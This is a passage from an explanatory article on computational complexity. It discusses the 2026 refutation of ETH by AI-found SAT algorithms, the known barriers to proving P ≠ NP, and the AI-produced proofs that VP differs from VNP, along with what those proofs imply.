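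Better constants would not make Anthropic's method usable. Majdoddin defines a class of algorithms that includes it and shows, using the main term of the running time, that none of them can beat the best earlier algorithms on formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. OpenAI's algorithm falls outside the class, but Majdoddin expects that even with plausible improvements it would need formulas of around 2^370,000 clauses. On the million-variable formulas that SAT solvers already settle, OpenAI's algorithm would be an exhaustive search, so the refutation has no practical effect on SAT solving.

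### The distance to P = NP

A faster algorithm for 3-SAT helps with another problem only if the translation into 3-SAT keeps the formula short. Fortnow points out that the new algorithm does not help with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through n cities, or with Subset Sum, which asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. The best algorithms for these still take about 2ⁿ and 2^(n/2) steps respectively. A natural translation of the travelling salesman problem has a variable for each city at each place in the tour, so 100 cities become 10,000 variables. Even if the new algorithm halved the exponent, it would take 2^5,000 steps, compared with about 2^100 for the existing method.

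Much smaller increases also cancel the gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses problems whose solutions must form a connected network. Expressing connectedness in a formula the natural way takes about n log n variables. The algorithm reduces the exponent by a factor of less than √log n, but the translation increases it by a factor of log n. Other problems do get faster algorithms, including Independent Set, which asks for a large group of people no two of whom are friends. Clique, the same problem with friends and strangers exchanged, therefore gets one too.

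Subexponential algorithms for every problem in NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where the exponent eventually falls below every fixed power of n, such as n^0.1 or n^0.01. Computational Complexity notes that OpenAI's result falls far short of this. With the constant set to 1, its exponent stays above n^0.99 for every formula with at least 16 variables. The next table compares possible running times for 3-SAT, of which only the first two are known to be achievable.

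| Steps for n variables | Exponent of 2 at n = 1 million | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 1,000,000 | Nothing new: this is exhaustive search |
| The bound of October 2026 | 967,000 | ETH is false |
| 2^(n^0.9) | 251,000 | The Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990 is false |
| 2^(√n) | 1,000 | Subexponential algorithms for problems that need fewer than n^1.99 variables |
| 2^((log n)²) | 397 | All of NP takes only slightly more than polynomial time |
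| n³ | 60 | P = NP |

Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis, in the third row, in 1990. It is older and weaker than ETH, and is in effect the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above 0. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show that many of the lower bounds derived from ETH still hold under this hypothesis, with exponents lower by an arbitrarily small amount. They contrast this with a *WIRED* headline that called decades of research irrelevant. They also list the weaker hypotheses that could still be true if this one were false, several of which would have to be false for P to equal NP.

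Some of ETH's consequences have nevertheless turned out to be false. Cluster Editing asks whether adding or removing at most k friendships would split a network into separate groups in which everyone is friends with everyone else. Cao and Chen conjectured that the problem has an algorithm whose running time is subexponential in k, but other researchers then showed that none exists if ETH is true. After ETH was refuted, *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gave such an algorithm.

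### How far confidence should move

The 3SUM and APSP conjectures specified exact exponents, so an improvement in the fourth decimal place was enough to refute them. P ≠ NP could still be true after enormous improvements, including every row of the last table except the bottom one. Errors about exact exponents are therefore weak evidence that experts are wrong about P versus NP. Experts have also made the opposite error, expecting a faster algorithm than can exist. The exponent of matrix multiplication is, roughly speaking, the smallest power of n that suffices to multiply two n-by-n tables. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2. OpenAI proved in November that it is 9/4.

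Gasarch responded by proposing weaker conjectures. He suggests that 3SUM might have no algorithm with an exponent below 1.5, that APSP might have none below about 2.5, and that, for some c between 0 and 1, 3-SAT might have no algorithm that runs in 2^(n^c) steps. He gives no argument for the numbers 1.5 and 2.5, and jokes that the first conjecture will last until an AI system reaches 1.499999. The 3-SAT conjecture is weaker than the Satisfiability Hypothesis because it only has to hold for one value of c, but it would still imply P ≠ NP.

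The refutation of ETH is more worrying for believers in P ≠ NP, because ETH was about the worst case of an NP-complete problem. ETH had no equivalent of the Cook–Levin theorem, but this difference from P ≠ NP is only one of degree, since a subexponential algorithm for Independent Set or any of several other well-studied problems would also have refuted ETH. People had been testing ETH through many different problems without discovering that it was false.

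How much this should matter depends on what one counts as the new evidence. Suppose someone gave P = NP a 3% chance and thought there was a 10% chance that ETH was false. P = NP would make ETH false, so the 10% includes the 3%. If this person learned only that ETH was false, their probability for P = NP would rise to 30%. But the AI systems produced a particular algorithm, which relies on algebraic identities that hold whether or not P = NP. If someone was about as likely to find this algorithm in either case, its discovery is little direct evidence about P versus NP. It mainly shows that experts can be wrong about 3-SAT, which justifies a smaller adjustment.

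OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which many experts had expected to be true. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that improving on the standard approximation methods is NP-hard for many problems. Gasarch counts himself right on one of his four favourite hardness assumptions. But the proof isn't direct evidence for P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, essentially every problem in P is NP-hard and the conjecture would be trivially true.

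Aaronson lowered his probability for P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when ETH was refuted. He raised it to 96% in November, after Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. These are one expert's informal estimates, but the size of the first change seems reasonable, because the algorithm that refuted ETH runs in barely less than exponential time and offers no known route to a polynomial-time one. That change multiplies the odds of P = NP by about 1.7, whereas a jump from 3% to 30% would multiply them by about 14.

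## Why has a proof been so hard to find?

A single algorithm was enough to refute each of the conjectures disproved in October, but a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out even algorithms that nobody has imagined. Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026). To decide whether a network contains k mutual friends, the algorithm writes the friendships as a table of zeros and ones and computes its eigenvalues, a standard list of numbers that describe the table. It answers yes if there are two primes p and q for which the pth and qth eigenvalues differ by more than 1/k. This doesn't work, but a proof must rule it out, along with infinitely many other procedures that have no obvious connection to friendship. In December, Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that a proof must also rule out every possible setting of a neural network's weights.

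A simple proof can rule out infinitely many algorithms. A reader of Fortnow's June post gave the example of the proof that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever halt. The time limit is the harder part, because fast algorithms exist for problems that look just like the hard ones.

2-SAT, which has two terms in each clause, is in P. So is XOR-SAT, in which each condition says whether an odd or even number of its variables are true. Suppose someone argues that 3-SAT must take 2ⁿ steps because a program has to spend at least one step rejecting each setting. 2-SAT also has 2ⁿ settings, so the same argument would prove that an easy problem is hard. In 2010 Vinay Deolalikar announced a proof of P ≠ NP that relied on statistical patterns in the solutions of random 3-SAT formulas. Sceptics noticed that random XOR-SAT has the same patterns, so they knew the proof was wrong before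 anyone found the mistake.

In 2025 the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* published another claimed proof. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, objected that it makes an unwarranted assumption about all SAT algorithms. Computational Complexity (2025) describes a more direct problem, an earlier algorithm that contradicts the claim. The journal article claimed that when n variables each take d values and each constraint involves two variables, every algorithm needs more than d^(cn) steps for any c below 1. More than two decades earlier, Ryan Williams had published an algorithm for this problem that takes about d^(0.8n) steps.

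The lower bounds that researchers can prove are far weaker than the ones they need. Showing that some problem in NP needs circuits that grow faster than every polynomial would prove P ≠ NP. But *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that nobody has shown that any problem in NP needs circuits that grow even slightly faster than linearly with the length of the input. Fortnow suggests that anyone trying to prove P ≠ NP should start by showing that SAT has no n² algorithm, and predicts that they will fail at that too.

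### Diagonalisation

Computer scientists do have one method for ruling out every program in a large class. They list the programs and define a problem, D, whose correct answer on input 1 is the opposite of program 1's answer, on input 2 the opposite of program 2's, and so on.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | yes | no | no |
| Program 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Program 3 | no | yes | no |
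| D | no | no | yes |

Every program on the list gets D wrong at least once, on the diagonal of the table. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in the 1960s, uses this idea to compare what programs can solve in different amounts of time. Here the input is the text of a program followed by any amount of padding, with total length n. The correct answer to D is the opposite of the answer the program gives on that same input within 2ⁿ steps, or no if the program has not finished by then. With enough padding, any polynomial-time program finishes within 2ⁿ steps and so gets D wrong on that input. D is therefore not in P, although simulating the program solves it in only a little more than 2ⁿ steps.

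This proves that P differs from EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. NP lies between the two, because exponential time is enough to try every piece of evidence. So NP must differ from P, from EXP, or from both, but nobody has proved which.

For the same method to prove P ≠ NP, D would have to be in NP. Its checker would then have a fixed time limit, such as n⁵ steps, but D's answers would have to contradict those of programs that take n⁶ or n¹⁰⁰ steps. The checker also receives a piece of evidence, but nobody knows how short evidence could reveal the outcome of every much longer computation.

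### Relativisation

Baker, Gill and Solovay showed in *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question* (1975) that arguments of this kind cannot settle P versus NP on their own. They considered programs with an oracle, an imaginary device that determines in one step whether a string of bits belongs to some fixed set. A proof relativises if it still works when every program and checker can consult the same oracle. The proof of the hierarchy theorem relativises because a simulator can pass a program's queries to the oracle, however the oracle works.

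One oracle, A, makes P equal NP. It identifies the winner of a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a formula, and the first player wins if the formula comes out true. A program can work out who wins using only a polynomial amount of memory, by exploring one line of play at a time and reusing the space. Every other problem that needs only polynomial memory can be translated into this game.

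A polynomial-time program with access to A can solve any problem solvable in polynomial memory, by translating it into a game and querying A once. Those problems include every one whose evidence can be checked in polynomial time with A's help, because a program with polynomial memory and no oracle could try every piece of evidence in turn and compute A's answers itself. So P and NP are the same for programs that have A.

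Another oracle, B, makes them differ. B is a set of strings, and the problem is whether it contains any string of length n. That is in NP for checkers with B, because the string itself is evidence that one question to B can confirm. To defeat every polynomial-time program, Baker and colleagues build B in stages, one for each program:

1. Choose a length n greater than any considered so far, and large enough that the program takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps.
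2. Run the program on an input of length n, using the part of B built so far, so that it finds no string of length n in B.
3. If the program answers yes, put no string of that length into B. If it answers no, add one that it did not ask about.

Either way, the program gives the wrong answer. A program that takes n² steps can ask about at most 100 of the 1,024 strings of length 10, so there is always a string it hasn't asked about that can be added without changing its answer.

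A relativising proof would also apply to programs with access to oracle A, for which P = NP, and to programs with access to oracle B, for which P ≠ NP. Such a proof therefore can't settle the question either way. Baker and colleagues concluded that studying specific, natural problems was more promising than using general constructions.

### Natural proofs

Many researchers turned to circuits, whose gates they could examine directly. In the 1980s they proved that small circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates cannot compute parity, which is whether an odd number of inputs are true. When most of the inputs are fixed in a suitable way, the output of any such circuit stops depending on the rest, so it cannot match parity, which depends on every input that remains free.

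Razborov and Rudich (1999), in *Natural Proofs*, work they first presented in 1994, found the same pattern in all the lower bounds they examined for circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates. Each proof identifies a property that the hard function has and easy functions lack. A function of n true-or-false inputs has a truth table with N = 2ⁿ entries, and a natural proof uses a property that is:

- constructive, meaning that a program can read the truth table and decide in time polynomial in N whether the function has the property
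- large, meaning that at least a fraction 1/Nᵏ of all functions have it, for some fixed k
- useful, meaning that functions with the property do not have polynomial-size circuits.

Such a property would break pseudorandom functions, which have small circuits and a secret key and are designed so that no efficient test can distinguish their outputs from coin tosses. The test that breaks them checks the truth table of an unknown function for the property. A pseudorandom function never passes, because it has a small circuit and the property is useful. A truly random function passes with probability at least 1/Nᵏ, because the property is large. This difference is big enough to count as a break, and the test is fast enough because the property is constructive.

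A test that runs in time polynomial in 2ⁿ can be far faster than trying every key, because n can be much smaller than the length of the key. Suppose the key has n⁴ bits. A function with 10 inputs would then have a key of 10,000 bits and a truth table of 1,024 entries. If the test took N³ steps, where N is the number of entries, it would finish in about a billion steps, whereas trying every key would take 2^10,000.

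A natural proof that SAT has no polynomial-size circuits would therefore give a fast attack on problems that cryptographers believe are hard. The barrier depends on that belief, specifically that some pseudorandom generator with a k-bit key withstands attacks of up to 2^(k^ε) steps for some ε above 0. The refutation of ETH does not threaten this assumption, because ε could be 0.01, and the exponent in the new 3-SAT algorithm's running time stays above n^0.99. Razborov and Rudich also proved, without any assumption, that no natural proof can show that the discrete logarithm, a problem used in cryptography, requires circuits of exponential size.

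Largeness might look easy to avoid, since SAT is a very special function and a proof could rely on what makes it special. Razborov and Rudich show why many methods cannot do this. Take any measure of difficulty for which joining two functions with AND or OR gives at most the sum of their difficulties. Let f have difficulty t, and choose a function g at random. Then f is the same as

(g and "f agrees with g") or (not g and "f differs from g").

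The difficulties of the four parts must add up to at least t, so at least one part has difficulty t/4 or more. But each part, taken separately, is a completely random function. For every choice of g to produce such a part, at least a quarter of all functions must have difficulty t/4 or more. A measure that proves one function hard therefore also proves that a large share of all functions are fairly hard.

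Diagonalisation escapes this barrier because it relies on a rare property, the ability to simulate a whole class of machines. *Algorithmic Approaches to Lower Bounds* (Tell, 2025) lists a 1982 theorem of Ravi Kannan's among the proofs that bypass the barrier. The VP ≠ VNP proofs of November 2026 also end in a diagonalisation, which Aaronson says should let them evade the barrier.

### Algebrisation

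Relativisation has a known way round it too. In the early 1990s researchers began to treat formulas as arithmetic. They wrote 1 for true and 0 for false, replaced "x and y" with xy, and replaced "not x" with 1 − x. The clause (a or b or c) then becomes

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c),

which has a value even when a is 7 or ½. These extra values help to catch a lie. Two long truth tables may differ in a single entry that a spot check would miss, but two different polynomials of low degree disagree at most points. Shamir used this method to prove the theorem about questioning an untrustworthy partner, which is false for programs with certain oracles. The proof succeeds because it uses the structure of the formula instead of treating it as a black box.

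Harry Buhrman, Fortnow and Thomas Thierauf then combined arithmetic with diagonalisation to avoid both barriers. They proved that polynomial-size circuits cannot solve every problem whose yes answers a randomised checker can confirm in exponential time. This raised the possibility that the same two techniques were enough to prove P ≠ NP.

In 2008, Aaronson and Wigderson proved in *Algebrization* that they are not. The paper extends an oracle the way researchers had extended formulas. If A is an oracle that answers 0 or 1, let Ã be a low-degree polynomial that gives the same answers on zeros and ones but also has values elsewhere. A proof of P ≠ NP algebrises if it also shows that some problem in NP with access to Ã is not in P with access to A. A proof of P = NP algebrises if it also shows that every problem in NP with access to A is in P with access to Ã.

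The known results based on arithmetic that fail to relativise do algebrise, but no proof that settles P versus NP can algebrise. To rule out an algebrising proof that P ≠ NP, A can again be the game oracle, with an extension Ã that a program can compute in polynomial memory. NP with Ã is then no more powerful than P with A. To rule out an algebrising proof that P = NP, Aaronson and Wigderson construct a different oracle for which some problem in NP with A is beyond P with Ã. They also show that algebrising methods cannot prove that NP needs circuits of more than linear size, which helps to explain why no one has yet proved even this much weaker statement.

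### Turning algorithms into lower bounds

Each barrier rules out a family of arguments but leaves open a proof of P ≠ NP by other means. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, points out that researchers would really like a theorem that all known techniques fail. He thinks ten years of failure by AI systems would probably not be an acceptable substitute, because the systems might miss connections between fields and the companies might stop trying.

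The best evidence that the barriers can be overcome is a theorem that avoids all three. In 2011 Ryan Williams proved that NEXP does not have polynomial-size ACC⁰ circuits. NEXP is like NP, except that checkers may take exponential time and read exponentially long evidence. ACC⁰ circuits have a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, plus gates that test whether the number of true inputs is a multiple of a fixed number, such as 6.

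Williams (2010) had already shown that slight improvements on exhaustive search for certain problems would imply lower bounds. For ACC⁰ the argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that every problem in NEXP has small ACC⁰ circuits.
2. By a version of the time hierarchy theorem, there is a problem L for which a checker needs about 2ⁿ steps, whatever form the evidence takes.
3. Translate an input of L into a 3-SAT formula. The formula has roughly 2ⁿ clauses, far too many to write down quickly, but a small circuit can produce any clause from its number.
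4. The supposition implies that if the formula is satisfiable, a small ACC⁰ circuit can describe a satisfying setting by giving the value of any variable from its number. The checker can take this circuit as evidence, in place of an exponentially long list of values.
5. To verify the evidence, build a circuit that takes a clause number and outputs true if the setting violates that clause. The setting is correct if no clause number makes the output true. Trying every number would take about 2ⁿ steps, but a faster satisfiability algorithm for ACC⁰ circuits takes noticeably fewer. The checker therefore solves L faster than step 2 allows, and the supposition must be false.

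Williams completed the proof by finding such an algorithm. The algorithm has to use the internal structure of the circuits, so the argument does not relativise, and the contradiction comes from diagonalisation, which is not natural. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (Williams, 2011) retells the proof from the point of view of someone trying to discover it.

Williams's result is still a long way from P ≠ NP, because NEXP is vastly larger than NP and ACC⁰ circuits are very weak compared with general ones. *Algebrization* had shown that extending the result from ACC⁰ to all polynomial-size circuits would need a proof that does not algebrise, but Williams's method is not subject to that limit. The method would need a satisfiability algorithm for general circuits that is sufficiently faster than exhaustive search, and none is known. Williams saw the connection between algorithms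 and lower bounds optimistically as a new path to lower bounds, and pessimistically as a sign that even slightly better algorithms may be very hard to find.

Researchers have since extended the method. *New algorithms and lower bounds for circuits with linear threshold gates* (2014) applies it to circuits with an added bottom layer of gates that take weighted votes. *Lower Bounds Against Sparse Symmetric Functions of ACC Circuits* (2020) lists other successes and notes that the approach could in principle prove circuit lower bounds for NP itself. Conversely, methods for proving that circuits are weak have led to faster satisfiability algorithms, including some for SAT with clauses of a fixed length, as Santhanam describes in *Ironic Complicity*.

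### Lower bounds from the algorithms of 2026

The algorithms that refuted ETH work on formulas, whereas Williams's method needs an algorithm for circuits. Translating a circuit into 3-SAT adds a variable for each gate, so on a circuit with n inputs the new algorithms beat exhaustive search only if the number of gates is roughly proportional to n.

That is enough for a modest lower bound. In 2013 Hamid Jahanjou, Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola had tightened Williams's connection and shown that if ETH were false, some problem that a program can solve in exponential time with an oracle for SAT would have no linear-size circuits. The refutation of ETH made this lower bound unconditional, though it applies to a much larger class than NP.

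Several papers from November 2026 take the connection further:

- *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) derives bounds for circuits with additional kinds of gates from algorithms that count solutions. OpenAI's Codex helped to develop parts of the argument.
- *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) uses a satisfiability algorithm to certify that certain truth tables have no small circuits. It then uses those tables to replace random bits in a checker, which gives a lower bound for NE, a slightly smaller class than NEXP, as one of the alternatives in its main theorems.
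- *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) shows that if a machine with guessed evidence takes t steps, an ordinary program can simulate it in a number of steps subexponential in t. Combined with the time hierarchy theorem, this means that some problem solvable in 2^(n/100) steps has no such machine that runs in linear time.

Satisfiability algorithms have led to new lower bounds, but researchers have not yet used them to prove that a problem in NP cannot be solved by circuits of even slightly more than linear size. To prove P ≠ NP this way, they would need to rule out much larger circuits, and do so for a problem in NP rather than for one in an exponential-time class.

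### Could the axioms leave the question undecided?

A proof might be hard to find because none exists. There is no evidence that P versus NP is undecidable from the standard axioms of mathematics, but Razborov studied much weaker systems of bounded arithmetic, which restrict the usual reasoning by induction. He showed that in certain of these systems, any proof that a function needs circuits of more than polynomial size can be recast as a natural proof. If strong pseudorandom generators exist, those systems therefore cannot prove any such lower bound.

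A proof that the standard axioms cannot decide P versus NP would also leave it unknown whether P equals NP. The Riemann hypothesis was different while it was open, because if it had been false, a finite calculation could have confirmed a counterexample. A proof that the axioms could not decide it would therefore have shown that it was true. A counterexample to P ≠ NP would be a program that solves 3-SAT in polynomial time, and no finite number of tests can confirm that a program works on every formula.

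## Does the proof that VP differs from VNP bring P versus NP closer?

In 1979 Leslie Valiant posed an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, in which addition and multiplication replace operations on bits. He thought this version might be easier, and complexity theorists came to regard it as a warm-up for the original problem. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both solved it by proving that VP, the counterpart of P, differs from VNP, the counterpart of NP. The theorem does not imply that P ≠ NP, but within two days related methods gave a kind of lower bound for ordinary circuits that nobody had proved before.

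### The determinant and the permanent

A table of numbers with a and b in its first row and c and d in its second has determinant ad − bc and permanent ad + bc. If the rows are 1, 2 and 3, 4, the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2 and the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. In an n-by-n table, each way of choosing one entry from each row without using a column twice gives a product of the chosen entries. The permanent is the sum of these products, and the determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of them.

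The signs make an enormous difference to the work. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) gives rough figures for known methods:

| Table | Products in the formula | Determinant (about n⁴ steps) | Permanent (about n² × 2ⁿ steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 3.6 million | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 20 by 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 160,000 | 420 million |
| 30 by 30 | 2.7 × 10³² | 810,000 | 970 billion |

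The determinant has a shortcut because subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves it unchanged. In the example, subtracting three times the first row from the second gives the rows 1, 2 and 0, −2. The determinant is still −2, which is now the product of the diagonal entries. The same step changes the permanent from 10 to −2, so it can't be used to compute the permanent.

Suppose the rows of the matrix are workers, the columns are jobs, and an entry is 1 if that worker can do that job and 0 otherwise. The permanent is then the number of ways to give every worker a different job. Deciding whether there is at least one way is in P, but Valiant proved that counting them all is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

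### VP and VNP

An algebraic circuit combines variables and constants using addition and multiplication gates, and it can reuse intermediate results any number of times. Computing ad + bc takes three gates. VP is the class of polynomial families, with one polynomial for each size n, whose circuit size, number of variables and degree all grow at most polynomially in n. The determinant is in VP. Row reduction uses division, but Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that Berkowitz's algorithm needs only additions and multiplications.

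A polynomial in VNP is the sum of a VP polynomial's values over all zero-one settings of some of its variables. The number of solutions to a formula can be written as such a sum once the formula is converted to arithmetic, so VNP is closer to counting solutions than to deciding whether one exists.

Valiant proved that the permanent is complete for VNP, meaning that one can obtain any other family in VNP by writing suitable variables and constants into the entries of a polynomially larger permanent. The proof treats the entry in row i and column j as the weight of a link from point i to point j. Choosing one entry from each row and column then selects links that form closed loops, which together cover all the points. In the two-by-two table, a and d are loops from each point to itself, while b and c make one loop through both. Valiant designed networks whose loops reproduce the terms of a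 given VNP polynomial, with small attachments whose weights cancel the unwanted terms.

The exception is arithmetic of characteristic 2, in which 1 + 1 = 0. Plus and minus are the same there, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. The Hamiltonian cycle polynomial can be used instead, because it is complete for VNP in every characteristic. It includes only those of the permanent's products whose links form a single loop through every point.

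### The bounds of November 2026

An internal version of Claude found Anthropic's proof and wrote the 70-page paper, along with about 73,000 lines of Lean, according to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. It shows that algebraic circuits for the permanent of an n-by-n table need at least

2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

gates, where Ω allows for a constant multiplier above 0. The same bound holds for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial over every field, that is, every number system with the usual four operations. OpenAI published its own proof a few hours later, also with a Lean version, but with 5/4 in place of 4/3. On 24 November it released a stronger bound, 2^(Ω((log n)²/(log log n)²)), as Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, records.

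Anthropic's bound equals n raised to a multiple of the cube root of log n. That exponent eventually exceeds every fixed number, which is all that VP ≠ VNP requires, but it grows slowly. The next table writes each bound as a power of n, with the constants set to 1.

| n | Anthropic, 23 November | OpenAI, 23 November | OpenAI, 24 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^27 (134 million) | n³ | n^2.3 | n^1.2 |
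| 2^64 | n⁴ | n^2.8 | n^1.8 |
| 2^256 | n^6.3 | n⁴ | n⁴ |
| 2^4096 | n^16 | n^8 | n^28 |

Any circuit for the permanent needs about n² gates just to use all the entries. Even with a constant of 1, Anthropic's bound exceeds n² only for tables larger than 256 by 256. But the previous record, a bound of about n² log log n that OpenAI proved earlier in 2026, was hardly better than n². The number of gates actually needed may be far higher than any of these bounds. At n = 2^27, Anthropic's bound is 2^81 gates, while the best known method uses more than 2^134,000,000.

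### Prices, cuts and diagonalisation

Anthropic's proof adapts a theory of tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of indices. Volker Strassen developed the theory in the 1980s to study matrix multiplication. He looked at ways of assigning a value to every tensor so that values multiply when two tensors combine, and a tensor's value never rises when someone simplifies it by working on its indices one at a time. If any such assignment gives tensor S a higher value than tensor T, nobody can turn T into S in this way. Conversely, Strassen proved that if no assignment gives S a higher value than T, one can convert many copies of T into equally many copies of S with little overhead.

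Fortnow's post on the blog Computational Complexity describes a proof with two cases, one settled by a rank argument and the other by diagonalisation. Strassen's converse may explain the split. It implies that if no measure shows a tensor to be hard to compute, the tensor must be easy to compute, and a proof can use that fact. Aaronson, who cautioned that he understood only a little so far, saw a difficult "compression" in both companies' papers, followed by diagonalisation. Such arguments usually assume that the permanent has small circuits and use them to compress larger computations. Eventually a small circuit computes a polynomial that was built to differ from every polynomial such circuits can compute, which is a contradiction.

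That polynomial is hard because of how it was constructed, rather than because of a property that a large share of polynomials have, so the natural proofs barrier should not apply. The barrier was also less firmly established for algebraic circuits. An algebraic version would imply that there is no efficient test on a polynomial's coefficients that gives zero for everything in VP but not for every polynomial. But Ramya, Saptharishi and Tengse showed that such tests do exist for the polynomials in VP with bounded coefficients. They did find a barrier to proving lower bounds against VNP itself, but it assumes that the permanent is exponentially hard.

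*Understanding the VP ≠ VNP Proof* (Lowengrub, 2026) explains a geometric version based on networks. Each link in a network gets a label, such as 1 or 2, and each point has one variable for every combination of labels on its links. Each labelling of the whole network therefore selects one variable per point. Multiplying the selected variables, then adding up these products over all labellings, gives a polynomial in VNP. For a triangle, this polynomial describes the multiplication of three matrices.

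A small circuit would break this polynomial into a few pieces. Each piece divides the points into two groups of roughly similar size, with little interaction between the groups. If every piece used the same division, linear algebra would give a lower bound on the number of pieces. For example, if 20 two-label links ran between the groups and each piece were a simple product of two factors, there would have to be at least 2^20 pieces, about a million. But different pieces may use different divisions, and then this argument fails.

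The new geometry deals with all the divisions at once. It places the ends of the links in a Euclidean space and weights each link by its length. For networks in which every balanced division cuts many links, such as large grids, one well-chosen placement limits the combined contribution of all the pieces. Within a week, Zhou, who directed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, proved VP ≠ VNP again using networks in which every two points are linked.

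### Geometric complexity theory

Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni had designed a research programme, geometric complexity theory, whose first target was this problem. They wanted to know how large a table must be for its determinant to equal a given permanent. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, and changing the sign of b gives a table of the same size with that determinant.

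Changing signs does not work for a three-by-three table. Its determinant has six products, three with a plus sign and three with a minus sign, and each group of three uses every entry in the table exactly once. Keeping the first group positive therefore requires an even number of sign changes, but making the second group positive requires an odd number.

The table therefore has to be larger, and its entries can combine several of the original variables with constants. Before November, researchers could prove only that an n-by-n permanent needs a determinant of size at least n²/2, the record that *The Algebraic Cost of a Boolean Sum* (2025) cites. Aaronson points out that the lower bound is now 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), because a smaller determinant would give too small a circuit for the permanent.

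Mulmuley and Sohoni hoped to prove this by comparing symmetries. Their programme studies all the polynomials that determinants of a given size can produce or approximate, and looks for a pattern of symmetry that the permanent would have to share if it were one of them. Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry, yet its bound also covers circuits that only approximate the permanent. Fortnow said that he could not tell what this means for the programme. Mulmuley and Sohoni also intended it for P versus NP itself, and the November proofs don't show that it would fail there, but the problem it tackled first has now been solved by other means.

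### What the theorem implies

Researchers can derive an algebraic separation from a Boolean one, but they don't know how to do the reverse. In 2000 Peter Bürgisser proved that if some problem in NP has no polynomial-size circuits, then VP ≠ VNP over every finite field. To see why, suppose that VP = VNP in arithmetic modulo 3. Small circuits could then count the solutions of a formula modulo 3. Adding suitable random conditions to a satisfiable formula leaves exactly one solution with reasonable probability. The count would then be 1, while an unsatisfiable formula would give 0, so small circuits could solve every problem in NP.

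Bürgisser also had to assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis for the fractions, the real numbers and other fields of characteristic zero. Circuits over these fields can contain constants with unlimited digits, and the hypothesis guarantees that these can be replaced by their short remainders modulo some reasonably small prime. His proof needs the hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions, one for each number field, whereas Claude's proof in November covers the Dirichlet L-functions. This gap no longer matters for VP versus VNP, because both companies have proved the conclusion directly.

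Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that many experts saw VP ≠ VNP as a prerequisite for resolving P versus NP. Bürgisser's theorem supports this only for the circuit form of P ≠ NP. Someone could in principle have proved P ≠ NP for programs without settling the algebraic question. But if VP had equaled VNP, then under Bürgisser's assumption small circuits would solve every problem in NP, and the circuit approach to P ≠ NP could not have worked.

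The proof that VP ≠ VNP should raise confidence in P ≠ NP only slightly, since experts already expected the result. Suppose someone gave P ≠ NP a 95% chance and VP ≠ VNP a 99% chance. Learning that VP ≠ VNP could then raise their confidence in P ≠ NP to at most 0.95/0.99, or just under 96%, however closely the two questions are related. Aaronson's increase from 95% to 96% is therefore about the most that the theorem alone could justify for someone with those beliefs.

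### Why P ≠ NP does not follow

An algebraic circuit for the permanent must compute the right polynomial, so it is correct for fractions as well as for 0 and 1, while a Boolean algorithm only has to be correct for 0 and 1. For example, x and x² are different polynomials, but they are equal when x is 0 or 1, so a Boolean algorithm can treat them as the same.

Boolean algorithms can also manipulate the digits of a number. For a table of whole numbers, the last binary digit of the permanent is easy to find because it equals the last binary digit of the determinant. In the example above, the permanent, 10, and the determinant, −2, are both even. An algebraic circuit over the fractions has no gate that extracts a digit, so the new lower bounds don't rule out methods that use digits in this way.

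Fortnow gives another reason to think algebraic circuits may be much weaker. The algebraic counterpart of SAT is to decide whether a VP circuit computes a nonzero polynomial. A randomised program can do this quickly by evaluating the circuit at random numbers, since a nonzero polynomial of low degree is rarely zero.

Even a Boolean version of the theorem would not settle P versus NP. Fortnow describes that version as the statement that polynomial-size Boolean circuits with about (log n)² layers cannot count the solutions of every problem in NP. Proving this would be a major result, but P could still equal NP if counting solutions were hard and deciding whether one exists were easy, as with matching workers to jobs.

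The theorem settles a question about proofs that formulas are unsatisfiable. In *Iterated Lower Bound Formulas*, Santhanam and Tzameret (2024) constructed formulas that lack polynomial-size proofs in a particular algebraic system exactly when VP ≠ VNP. The theorem therefore implies that these formulas have no polynomial-size proofs in that system. Proving P ≠ NP this way would require a similar limit for every possible proof system.

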